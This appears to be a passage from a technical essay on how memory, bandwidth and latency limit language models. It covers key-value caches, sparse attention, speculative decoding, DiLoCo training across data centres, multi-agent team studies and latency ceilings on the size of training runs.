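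Williams cuts the *t*-step computation into blocks of *b* steps. In each block, the machine can reach only cells close to where it started the block, so the block's result depends on the results of a few earlier blocks. This gives a tree, with the last block at the top, the blocks it depends on below it, and so on down to the input. Working through the tree in the obvious way saves no memory, because it requires storing a result of about *b* bits at each of up to *t*/*b* levels, or about *t* bits in total.

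James Cook and Ian Mertz's 2024 algorithm avoids this by using the same workspace at every level. It adds each new result to the numbers already there, in a way that lets it subtract them later. Apart from the shared workspace, it needs only about log *b* bits per level. The total is roughly *b* + (*t*/*b*) log *b*, which is smallest when *b* is about the square root of *t* log *t*. For a trillion steps, this means about 160,000 blocks of 6 million steps each.

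The method saves memory but takes an enormous amount of time. To make the additions and subtractions work, it has to turn each block into a polynomial, which takes a number of steps exponential in *b*. For blocks of 6 million steps, the number of steps needed for this conversion has around two million digits. *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (Asadi and Cleve, 2026) gives a way to evaluate such trees in polynomial time with only a little more memory. However, the time is polynomial in the size of the tree, and Williams's trees are exponentially large.

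The theorem also does not cover every computer. Williams proved it for the multitape Turing machine, which reads and writes on several long tapes and moves one cell at a time. An ordinary computer can jump to any memory address, and for such machines the theorem is known to hold only if the order of the jumps is easy to work out in advance. Communications of the ACM's *You Need Much Less Memory than Time* describes the general case as open. A computation with a fixed wiring diagram is easier to handle. Shalunov (2026) proved that a circuit of *s* logic gates needs memory proportional only to the square root of *s* log *s*. This applies to much of a neural network's arithmetic, which follows a fixed pattern.

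Nobody had improved Williams's original bound by August 2026, according to *Improve TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[sqrt(t log t)]*, a page that tracks the problem. One preprint claimed to remove the logarithm, but its author found an error and withdrew it in January 2026. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026) removes it, but only for a machine that can also use a huge amount of memory already full of other data, which it must restore exactly. In *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity* (2026), Williams announced further results for machines other than multitape machines.

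Machines that toss coins are harder to run in less memory, because recomputing a block requires seeing the same tosses again. Raz's learner has the same difficulty with its examples. Ben Daniel showed in *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) that such a computation of *t* steps fits in memory proportional to *t* divided by the square root of log *t*. For a trillion steps, that saves a factor of only about six.

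Williams's theorem also shows that some problems solvable with *n* memory cells need nearly *n*² steps. If a machine could solve every such problem in, say, *n*^1.9 steps, the theorem implies that it could also do so with only about *n*^0.95 cells. That would contradict a 1965 proof that a machine with substantially more memory can always solve some problems that a machine with less cannot. Running time can exceed the number of cells because a machine can erase and reuse them. Most theorists expect the true gap between time and memory to be far larger.

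With unlimited processing time, a machine that could reread its input would need very little working memory for most of what computers do today. Unlimited memory would not reduce processing nearly as much, because the machine would still have to carry out every step at least once.

### The working memory of a language model

Language models make the opposite trade, spending memory to avoid repeating work. For every token it reads, each layer of a transformer computes a key, which later tokens use to judge how relevant this one is, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. Keys and values do not change as the text continues, so the model keeps them in a key-value cache. Its size in bytes is

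2 × layers × key-value heads × width × bytes per number × tokens.

The factor of 2 is there because the model stores both keys and values. A head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in a layer, and the width is the length of the vectors it uses. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of width 128. At 2 bytes per number, its cache takes 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes, for each token, and about 330 gigabytes for a million tokens. The model's parameters take another 140 gigabytes, and an H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes.

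The million tokens take up only about 4 megabytes as plain text. The model could recompute the whole cache from this text, but without the cache it would have to process all million tokens again for each token it wrote. The example already saves memory by having 64 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values. If each head had its own, the cache would take 2.6 terabytes. The AI company Zyphra has developed a method that shrinks the cache further by running attention on compressed vectors, and developers can also store the numbers less precisely. Even with these methods, the cache grows in proportion to the text, and the chip needs enough bandwidth to read it quickly.

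### What fits and what the model uses

A model may accept a long text and still use it badly. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) tested this by hiding one sentence in a text and asking a question that shared almost no words with it. For example, the sentence might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask which character has been to Dresden. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 99.3% of these questions correctly when the text was short, but only 69.7% when it was 32,000 tokens long. The model could accept four times that length, so the hidden sentence was in its working memory.

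A model can do worse on a longer input even when it can find everything relevant in it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du et al., 2025) reports that performance on mathematics, programming and question-answering tasks fell by 14% to 85% as the input grew, even when models could repeat all the relevant passages word for word. It still fell when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with blank space, and even when they blocked the models from attending to anything irrelevant. Asking a model to recite the evidence before solving the problem helped, since this turns a long problem into a short one. More memory would not have helped these models, because they already held the evidence and could find it. They lacked some skill in using it at that length, which better training might supply.

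These models date from 2025 or earlier, and context lengths have grown since. By November 2026, Zyphra was running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with a million tokens of context. Some newer designs also work better at lengths not used in training. *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right*, from July 2026, reports a model that performs about as well as one with full attention and keeps working on texts longer than any it was trained on.

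### Reading only part of the text

Full attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. For the 80-layer model above, comparing one new token with a million earlier ones and mixing in their values takes about 2.6 trillion FLOP. The rest of the model needs only about 140 billion FLOP per token. (The best-known proofs that exact attention cannot avoid quadratic growth rested on a hypothesis that fell in October 2026.)

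Linear attention and state-space models replace the growing cache with a summary of fixed size, which they update after each token, so each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. But a fixed number of bits cannot hold every detail of a text that keeps getting longer, and the model has to select what to keep before it receives the question. In *Online Vector Quantized Attention*, Alonso, Figliolia and Millidge note that such models struggle with long contexts, and propose a design that aims for a better compromise.

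Raz's theorem applies directly to these models when they learn from examples in a prompt, because they read each example once and keep only the summary. But with a 10-megabyte summary, the bound matters only for secrets longer than about 45,000 bits. The more practical problem is losing ordinary details, such as a name or a number from an early page.

Sparse attention keeps the whole cache but reads only the parts that seem relevant, which can greatly reduce the compute needed for the attention step. However, *Superlinear Multi-Step Attention* (2026) points out that choosing what to read can still take quadratic time if the model has to score every earlier token or block.

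A hierarchy can also reduce the number of comparisons needed to make the choice. Suppose the model divides a million tokens into 100 sections, each section into 100 passages, and each passage into 100 tokens. It scores the 100 sections and keeps the best ten, scores the 1,000 passages in those and keeps the best ten, then scores the 1,000 tokens that remain. This takes 2,100 comparisons instead of a million. However, the model may miss the one sentence that matters if the summary of its section doesn't reflect it. *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* argues that earlier methods that read the text in chunks performed poorly because their selection was inaccurate, and it trains the selection together with the rest of the model.

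Zyphra Hierarchical Attention, which Zyphra announced on November 5, 2026, searches a tree in this way. At each level it follows as many branches as it needs to cover a chosen share of the estimated relevance, so it reads more when the relevant material is scattered. With suitable settings, the amount of computation grows more slowly than the square of the text's length. Zyphra converted existing models to this design with a few billion tokens of extra training, a small amount by current standards. It reports that they performed as well as before on difficult tests of long-context reasoning, programming and retrieval while reading only a small part of the text.

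Selection can also speed up training. In Nous Research's *Lighthouse Attention*, a model trains mostly on selected tokens, then briefly on full attention at the end. The attention calculation ran about 17 times faster than usual at 512,000 tokens, but training as a whole was only 1.4 to 1.7 times faster at 98,000 tokens. The overall gain was smaller because the shorter length leaves fewer comparisons to avoid and attention is only part of the work of training. The finished models did at least as well as models trained with full attention throughout.

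These selective methods save processing and bandwidth more than memory. They all still have to keep the cache somewhere, because any token may become relevant later.

### Learning after deployment

Most language models stop changing their parameters when training ends. Whatever a model picks up during a conversation is in its cache and disappears when the computer deletes the cache. Judging by the arithmetic, a shortage of memory doesn't seem to be the cause.

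With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, recording each token exactly takes 17 bits. If a model reads a million tokens a day, an exact record of a year's reading takes about 6 billion bits, which is less than a gigabyte. By Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters has room for 140 billion bits. Even if those parameters were already full, adding about 5% more would make enough room for the whole year's record.

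Getting the knowledge into the parameters is the harder part. Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached 2 bits per parameter only after seeing each fact 1,000 times, whereas a new employee may need to hear a colleague's name only once or twice. Further training on new material also tends to damage what a network already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old examples with the new ones, but every update then requires more training. They still seem to lack a method that uses little compute to add a fact after one or two readings without damaging other knowledge.

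A model can write notes to a file and search them later. This works well for a customer's address, but less well for a skill that the model would have to practise. With unlimited working memory, the model described above could instead keep the whole year in its cache, which would take about 120 terabytes. Full attention over that cache would need nearly a quadrillion FLOP for every new token, or about a second on an H100 running at full speed.

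## Bandwidth between memory, chips and copies of a model

A processor can only work on numbers that have reached it, so a machine with plenty of memory may still spend most of its time waiting for data. That data may come from the chip's own memory, from other chips training the same model, or from other copies of the finished model.

### Reading the parameters

Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP a job performs for each byte it moves. The matching ratio for a chip is its FLOP per second divided by its bandwidth. The H100 chip performs 989 trillion FLOP per second and moves 3.35 trillion bytes per second, which gives 295 FLOP per byte. If a job's intensity is below 295, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic and bandwidth limits the H100's speed, while above 295 the limit is the processor.

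Writing text has a very low arithmetic intensity. To produce one token, an ordinary model uses every parameter once, and the processor has room for only a small part of them, so the chip has to read them all from memory again for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each must move 140 gigabytes. At 3.35 terabytes per second this takes about 42 milliseconds. The arithmetic is about 140 billion FLOP, which takes 0.14 milliseconds. The chip writes about 24 tokens a second, and its processor is idle more than 99% of the time. (The model is too large for one H100, so in practice two or more chips would share it. Each would read its own part, and both times would fall by the same factor.)

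When a model reads a prompt, by contrast, all the tokens are available at the start, so the chip can use each parameter for all of them at once. A prompt of 1,000 tokens needs about 142 milliseconds of arithmetic but still only 42 milliseconds of data movement, so compute is the limit.

Newer chips are faster at both. NVIDIA publishes totals for a data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin chips, the 2026 generation. They come to 4,000 trillion FLOP per second for each chip in a 16-bit format, 50,000 trillion in a 4-bit format, and a bandwidth of 20 terabytes per second. (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gives 22.) For one token from the same model, the times are:

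| Chip and number format | Data to move | Time to move it | Time for arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16 bits | 140 gigabytes | 42 ms | 0.14 ms |
| Rubin, 16 bits | 140 gigabytes | 7 ms | 0.035 ms |
| Rubin, 4 bits | 35 gigabytes | 1.75 ms | 0.003 ms |

Rubin generates text six times as fast as the H100 in the 16-bit format, but moving the data still takes 200 times as long as the arithmetic. Calculations of this kind can predict real speeds well. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) built a more detailed one in *LIMINAL*, and its predictions for existing hardware were off by 7.6% on average.

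### Getting more out of each read

A chip that serves many users simultaneously can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. With 100 users, the H100 still needs 42 milliseconds to read the parameters, and the arithmetic takes only 14, so it writes 100 tokens in the time it needed for one. At about 295 users the two times are equal, and total output has risen from 24 to about 7,000 tokens a second, although no single user gets text any faster.

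That calculation leaves out the key-value cache, which is different for each user and so, unlike the parameters, has to be read separately for each one. If every user has 10,000 tokens of text, the caches of 295 users take up about 970 gigabytes, seven times as much as the parameters. Generating one token for every user then takes 330 milliseconds of data movement, compared with about 50 milliseconds of arithmetic, and total output drops to about 900 tokens a second.

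Mixture-of-experts models need many more users to keep the processor busy. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts, an expert handles only one token in 32 on average. Using each expert's parameters 295 times per read would therefore require about 9,400 users.

Storing parameters at lower precision reduces the data that must move from memory to the chip. Using 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 lets a model generate text up to four times as fast, even if the chip converts the numbers back to 16 bits before multiplying them. But rounding too coarsely makes the model's predictions worse.

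Speculative decoding generates text faster for a single user. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. This takes barely longer than generating one token, because the chip reads the large model's parameters only once. If the large model gives a drafted token probability *p* and the small model gave it probability *q*, the program keeps the token with probability *p*/*q*, or always if *p* is at least *q*. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement at random from the tokens with *p* > *q*, in proportion to *p* − *q*. With this rule, every possible text is exactly as likely as if the large model had generated it alone.

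Suppose the small model has a billion parameters and drafts four tokens at a time, each with an 80% chance of passing the large model's check. Each round then yields 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴, or about 3.4 tokens on average, including one that the large model supplies itself. On the H100, drafting takes 2.4 milliseconds and checking takes 42, so 3.4 tokens take about 44 milliseconds instead of the 141 that the large model would need alone. The large model does the arithmetic for five tokens to get 3.4, but this adds almost no time while the processor is mostly idle. A chip that already serves hundreds of users may have no idle processing capacity, in which case the gain shrinks or disappears.

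### The supply of fast memory

Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, argue that memory and the links between chips, rather than compute, are the main obstacles to running language models. They report that from 2012 to 2022 the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep growing. The figures for Rubin support this only partly. From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed rose about fourfold and bandwidth about sixfold, so the gap narrowed for 16-bit arithmetic. The largest increase in speed came in the 4-bit format, where Rubin can perform 2,500 FLOP for every byte it moves.

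Ma and Patterson also found that longer texts, longer reasoning, mixtures of experts and retrieval all increase the demand for memory. The one exception they found among recent trends in model design is the diffusion model, which mainly needs more compute because it produces a whole answer at once and then refines it. They add that a large model spread over many chips sends many small messages for every token, and that delay matters more than bandwidth for small messages.

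AI chips get most of their bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked next to the processor. One proposal is to stack flash memory, the kind used for storage in phones, in the same way. A flash stack could hold about 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for HBM, and supply data at the same rate. But each read would take longer to start, and repeated writing wears flash out. Flash would therefore suit parameters, which do not change while a model is in use, but not a key-value cache, which grows with every token.

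Another option is to keep everything in the processor chip's own memory, which is very fast but small. According to Ma and Patterson, the chip companies Cerebras and Groq both tried this and later had to add external memory because language models became too large for their chips. NVIDIA nevertheless paid $20 billion for Groq's design, according to TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), and has included a Groq chip without HBM in its Rubin generation of systems.

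Memory was also scarce in 2026. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a projection that data centres would take about 70% of the world's memory output that year. Three companies make more than 90% of DRAM, the standard working memory and the basis of HBM. According to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew by about 4%. So the average price must have risen to about four and a half times its level a year earlier.

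A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and usually takes several years to start production. In *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, Herbst (2026) reports that the head of the Taiwanese memory company Team Group expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and thinks supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) describes shortages in other industries and raises the possibility that current investment will lead to overcapacity. The memory shortage affects how many copies of a model companies can run and what each one costs, but not what a given copy can do.

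### What training machines send each other

When a model is trained on many machines, several groups of chips usually each hold a full copy of it and work on different text. At each step, each group computes a gradient, which contains one number for each parameter and shows how to change the parameters to reduce the loss on that group's text. The groups average their gradients and all make the same change, so their copies stay identical.

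For a model with 12 billion parameters, a gradient at 2 bytes per number is 24 gigabytes, or 192 gigabits. Links inside a data centre can carry this quickly. Sending it between distant data centres over a 5-gigabit-per-second link takes at least 38 seconds. If the arithmetic for a training step takes 5 seconds, the chips sit idle almost 90% of the time, and 100,000 steps take 50 days instead of 6.

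DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), a method from Google DeepMind, lets each group train alone for a number of steps, *H*. Each of the *M* groups then works out how far its parameters have moved, and the groups average these movements:

Δ = (1/*M*) × the sum over all groups of (old parameters − new parameters).

They treat the average as a single large gradient, use it to update the shared parameters once, and continue from there. With *H* = 24, they send one twenty-fourth as much data in total, but they still send all 24 gigabytes at once, and the chips wait for the transfer to finish. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and sends a different one at each step while the chips keep training. With 24 fragments, each is one gigabyte and takes 1.6 seconds to send at 5 gigabits per second.

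The copies drift apart between exchanges, so these methods do not perform the same calculation as ordinary training and could produce a worse model. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports almost no loss of quality with the newest version. In real training runs, its models averaged 64.1% across a set of tests, against 64.4% with ordinary training. In a simulation of eight data centres, the required bandwidth fell from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84, a factor of about 236. The paper also reports training a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods could have.

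*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) compares the method with ordinary training in more detail. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training, and 58.8 on tests with images, compared with 58.7. A mixture-of-experts model scored half a point lower on text and 0.2 higher on images. The DiLoCo team attributes these differences to chance, which is plausible because they are small and go in both directions. The method also matched ordinary training in a comparison of models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters.

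*DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a method related to DiLoCo for models above 100 billion parameters. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* relaxes the exchange between copies of a model further by keeping the copies only approximately equal. In tests on models of up to a billion parameters, much smaller than leading models, it kept the chips busier than DiLoCo did and made comparable training progress.

The newest DiLoCo also reduces the time chips spend waiting because of failures, which extra bandwidth cannot do. If each chip fails once a year, a system of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds, and in ordinary training each failure stops work everywhere. In the team's simulation, ordinary training did useful work only 58% of the time, even when it could continue without the broken chips. Training with eight groups of chips that did not wait for each other did useful work 88% of the time.

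Chips within a group still need fast links because they exchange data many times during each training step. Groups now need far less bandwidth between them because the training method has changed. At the sizes tested so far, unlimited bandwidth between data centres would improve the finished model by at most a fraction of a point.

### Free communication between copies

Suppose a million copies of a model each read a million tokens a day, with no limit on communication between them. They could share everything they read. Processing a day's text would be harder than sending it, because the text takes up only about 4 terabytes but contains a trillion tokens. A single copy with 70 billion parameters, running on an H100 at full speed, would need four and a half years to read them, not counting the computation for attention. If every copy read everything, the copies would together do that work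 a million times.

Pooling the learning would take far less compute. Training on a text takes about three times as much compute as reading it, so one copy could learn from the trillion tokens in a day on about 5,000 H100s. It could then send its new parameters, 140 gigabytes, to all the other copies. People cannot copy skills from one brain to another like this. Unlimited bandwidth would make the copying instant, but it would not make the training instant or prevent catastrophic forgetting.

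Copies could also send each other their internal states. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 produces each token from a state of 8,192 numbers, or about 131,000 bits, while the token itself carries only about 17 bits. An identical copy that receives the same text can compute the same state, so sending the state saves computation but adds no information.

Sending the cache instead of rebuilding it from the text can save a lot of time. Rebuilding the cache for a million tokens would take an H100 about 24 minutes at full speed. The link between Rubin chips, which NVIDIA says runs at 3.6 terabytes per second, could deliver the finished 330-gigabyte cache in about a tenth of a second. Researchers are working on methods that let models communicate partly in this way. *HyLaT* (2026), for example, combines text with internal states.

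### Teams of agents

An agent is a model that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions, such as searching the web or running a program. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that a team of agents with unlimited bandwidth between them can reproduce any single agent, because each member can pass on everything it has seen and done. Such a team therefore need not do worse than one agent working alone. Real teams send short messages instead, and their results vary widely.

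Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program simply put their answers together. In the others, the agents reported to a coordinator, talked to each other, or did both. Single agents and teams had the same total computing budget. The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's success rate.

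| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change was −0.3%. Financial analysis divides naturally into parts, so one agent could read regulatory filings while another followed the news. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the last. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the object. In a team, one agent researched the recipe and another checked the inventory, although neither job needed a separate agent. Adding agents usually made things worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more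 than about 45% of the time.

Teams whose agents communicated succeeded 45% to 48% of the time overall, against 37.0% for teams whose agents worked separately. But single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, and success stopped rising once agents sent about four messages in every ten turns. Every message used part of a fixed budget that the agents could have spent on reasoning, so these results don't show what communication would do without that tradeoff. Kim and colleagues suggest that sharing internal states could change the results by reducing how much of the budget each message uses.

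Later studies looked more closely at the budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave a single agent and a team the same number of reasoning tokens on questions that require combining several facts, and found that the single agent did as well as the team or better. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies, many of which had compared a team with a single answer from one model, so the team also had the advantage of more attempts. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than a single model given several attempts or a matched budget. In one of the nine studies, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated their answers were right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote among five separate attempts, with no communication between them, reached 74.7%.

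Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proved that if all agents start with the same evidence, their messages cannot add information about the answer. Discussion may still help because it applies more computation to the evidence, but voting or longer reasoning by one agent also does this and may help as much or more.

Communication can matter much more when agents hold different evidence. Suppose three agents each hold one random bit and must determine whether the number of 1s is odd. Two agents who share their bits can still only guess, but all three together can work out the answer. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) found in experiments that messages helped when an agent's own view lacked useful context.

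How much a message can safely leave out depends on the task and the model. Yu and colleagues gave agents the same series of subtasks, showing each agent either the full record of earlier work or only a short message about it. In a household game where the next agent needed only an object's location, short messages raised the weakest model's success rate by 19 percentage points and the strongest model's by 2. A short message spares the agent a long record full of irrelevant detail, which strong models can cope with anyway. On travel plans with strict overall requirements, such as keeping the whole trip consistent, short messages raised the middle model's pass rate by 16 points but lowered the strongest model's by 23. The strongest model could have used the details that the messages left out.

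Larger teams also spend more of their effort on coordination. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent on a set of web development tasks was lowest with about eight agents and rose beyond that. Even with unlimited bandwidth, every agent would still need processing time to read the messages it receives.

### When speed becomes ability

Memory bandwidth affects how fast a model generates text and what it costs to run. Given the same text, the same model gives the same answers at 24 tokens a second as at 7,000. Slow links between training machines mainly lengthen training, so they limit ability only if they make a run too long to be feasible. Limits on messages between agents can directly reduce what the agents can do, because an agent that never receives a necessary fact can't make up for it by working longer.

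A faster model can solve harder problems when there is a deadline and more reasoning improves its answers. In one minute, the 70-billion-parameter model can write about 1,400 tokens of reasoning at the H100's bandwidth and about 8,500 at Rubin's. If the H100 had unlimited bandwidth but the same processor, the model could write about 166,000 tokens, or 424,000 if attention to the growing text added no arithmetic. The model can try several approaches to a problem and check each one in 166,000 tokens, but usually not in 1,400.

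At its present bandwidth, the H100 would take a little over two hours to write those 166,000 tokens. Waiting two hours instead of a minute may hardly matter to a mathematician working on a proof, but an air traffic controller with two aircraft on converging paths would need the answer within the minute.

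## Delay and steps that must be taken in order

More bandwidth shortens the wait for a large file but hardly affects the wait for a short message. If New York and San Francisco shared a link of 5 gigabits per second, sending a 24-gigabyte gradient would take 38 seconds, and ten times the bandwidth would cut that to about 4. A one-kilobyte message would take only 1.6 microseconds (millionths of a second) to send, but light needs at least 14 milliseconds to cover the distance, so more bandwidth could shorten the wait by no more than 1.6 microseconds.

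Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so it crosses a 100-metre data centre in a third of a microsecond. Most of the delay inside a data centre comes from starting calculations and passing messages through network equipment, which takes a few microseconds each time. This delay matters only if a machine has to wait millions of times in a row.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the serial part of a job limits how much extra processors can speed it up. If a share *s* of the work must run in order and the rest divides perfectly among *n* processors, the job runs faster by a factor of

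1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one processor, and 5 of those hours are serial work, which must be done in sequence. The job takes 9.75 hours with 20 processors and 5.1 hours with 1,000. It still takes 5 hours with unlimited processors, so 5% of serial work limits the speedup to a factor of 20.

John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people usually buy a larger machine to do a larger job. If the parallel part grows a thousandfold while the serial part stays at 5 hours, 1,000 processors finish in 100 hours what would take one processor almost 11 years. Training a larger language model gives the chips more parallel work, but it also lengthens the serial part.

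### Splitting a training run

In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) estimated how large a three-month training run these delays would allow. Hardware and methods go out of date, so developers rarely train a model for more than six months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*.

There are four main ways to divide the work:

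| Method | What each group of chips handles | When groups exchange data |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Its own share of the text, with a full copy of the model | Once per update |
| Tensor parallelism | A part of each matrix | After every one or two multiplications |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | When text passes to the next group's layers |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model | In every layer with experts |

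Developers combine these methods because the number of chips is the product of the splits, while the traffic from each method grows only with the number of ways that method splits the work. Training Falcon-180B, for example, used 4,096 chips, with the text split 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrices 8 ways.

Two kinds of waiting remain with all of these methods. Each layer needs the output of the layer before it, and to compute a gradient the chips must go through all the layers forwards and then backwards. Each update also needs the parameters that the previous update produced.

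A pipeline keeps chips busy even though each layer needs the previous layer's output. If eight groups of chips each hold an eighth of the layers and the text goes through in one piece, seven of them are idle at any moment. Cutting the text into 56 pieces lets the groups work on different pieces simultaneously, like an assembly line, and reduces the idle time to 7/63, or 11%. Newer schedules fill those gaps with parts of the gradient calculation that no other group is waiting for. Each piece must still pass through every layer in order.

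### The critical batch size

The text that the chips process for one update is called a batch. A small batch gives a noisy gradient, much as a small opinion poll gives a noisy forecast. Doubling a small batch makes each update almost twice as useful, so training needs about half as many updates. Once the gradient is already precise, more text adds little. McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the progress from one update is roughly

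greatest possible progress / (1 + critical batch size / batch size).

At the critical batch size, an update makes 50% of the maximum possible progress. With a batch ten times larger, it makes 91%, so ten times the arithmetic gives only 1.8 times the progress.

Larger models need more updates in a row. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used rule from 2022, the most efficient amount of training text is about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore needs ten times as many tokens and, if the batch stays the same size, ten times as many updates. Each update also takes ten times as much arithmetic. To finish in the same time, the developer needs 100 times as many chips, and each chip does only a tenth as much work per update.

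Smaller pieces of work are less efficient. Halving the sides of two square matrices cuts the arithmetic of multiplying them to an eighth, but cuts the data to move only to a quarter. On an H100 using 8-bit numbers, matrices with sides shorter than about 900 take longer to move than to multiply. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation, H100s fell below 80% of a single chip's efficiency in runs above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The threshold for the previous generation, the A100, was slightly higher, at 3 × 10^28. The H100 does arithmetic much faster than the A100, but its connections did not improve as much.

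### The ceiling

Developers can compensate for low efficiency by adding chips, but not for latency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, however small the matrices. They roughly doubled this to 9 microseconds to allow for sending the result to other chips. This delay is negligible in present training runs, where a multiplication takes 1 to 10 milliseconds. It becomes important when a run uses so many chips that the arithmetic takes almost no time.

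Epoch AI gives a simplified calculation for a model with 120 layers, each with two large multiplications in a row. A forward and backward pass takes 480 multiplications, or 4.3 milliseconds. Three months is 7.9 million seconds, enough for about 1.8 billion updates. With batches of 4 million tokens, the model trains on 7,300 trillion tokens. The Chinchilla rule pairs that much data with a model of about 365 trillion parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the total is about 1.6 × 10^31 FLOP.

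In general, the largest number of parameters is

(training time × batch size) / (80 × layers × delay),

where 80 is the 4 multiplications per layer times the 20 tokens per parameter. The compute grows with the square of this number. Doubling the batch size or the length of the run therefore raises the ceiling fourfold, and cutting the delay to a tenth raises it a hundredfold. Small errors in the assumptions have equally large effects, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

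They also simulated better hardware, to see how far it would extend efficient training:

| H100 system | Largest efficient run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| As sold | 2 × 10^28 |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10^29 |
| The fast links used within groups of eight chips extended to all chips | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both changes | 5 × 10^31 |
| Delays cut to a tenth and unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10^31 |

Shorter delays alone raise the limit by a factor of 5 and faster links alone by a factor of 20, but together they raise it by a factor of 2,500. Making the network's bandwidth unlimited after that less than doubles the limit.

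### The estimate in 2026

The largest known training run is still well below both limits. Our World in Data, a research site that publishes figures from Epoch AI, reported in December 2026 that the highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The threshold of 2 × 10^28 FLOP is about 21 times that figure, and the ceiling is about 21,000 times it. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no estimate, so a larger run may already have taken place.

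Training compute for notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.3 a year since 2010. If the largest runs continue at that rate, they will reach the threshold in late 2028 and the ceiling in 2033. They may slow sooner, because the world's total AI computing capacity grows by a factor of only about 3.3 a year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, the dates become 2029 and 2035. A run at the ceiling would need about 630 million of NVIDIA's Rubin chips working at full 16-bit speed for three months.

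Newer chips have probably raised the threshold. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula for bandwidth-limited runs, the threshold rises with the fourth power of network bandwidth and the square of memory bandwidth, and falls with the fourth power of arithmetic speed. Rubin increases arithmetic speed fourfold and memory bandwidth sixfold. If the slowest network links also became 4 times faster, the threshold would rise 36-fold, to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP. If they became only twice as fast, it would little more than double. The ceiling depends on latency, which improved more slowly than any other important measure of chip performance between 2017 and 2024.

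The critical batch size could change the result much more than the hardware could. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a million times more compute would allow batches only ten times larger. A study by Zhang and colleagues, published a few days before theirs, found that it grows faster, in proportion to the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.47. Epoch AI calculates that this would move the threshold to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. An estimate from DeepSeek would move it to 3 × 10^33.

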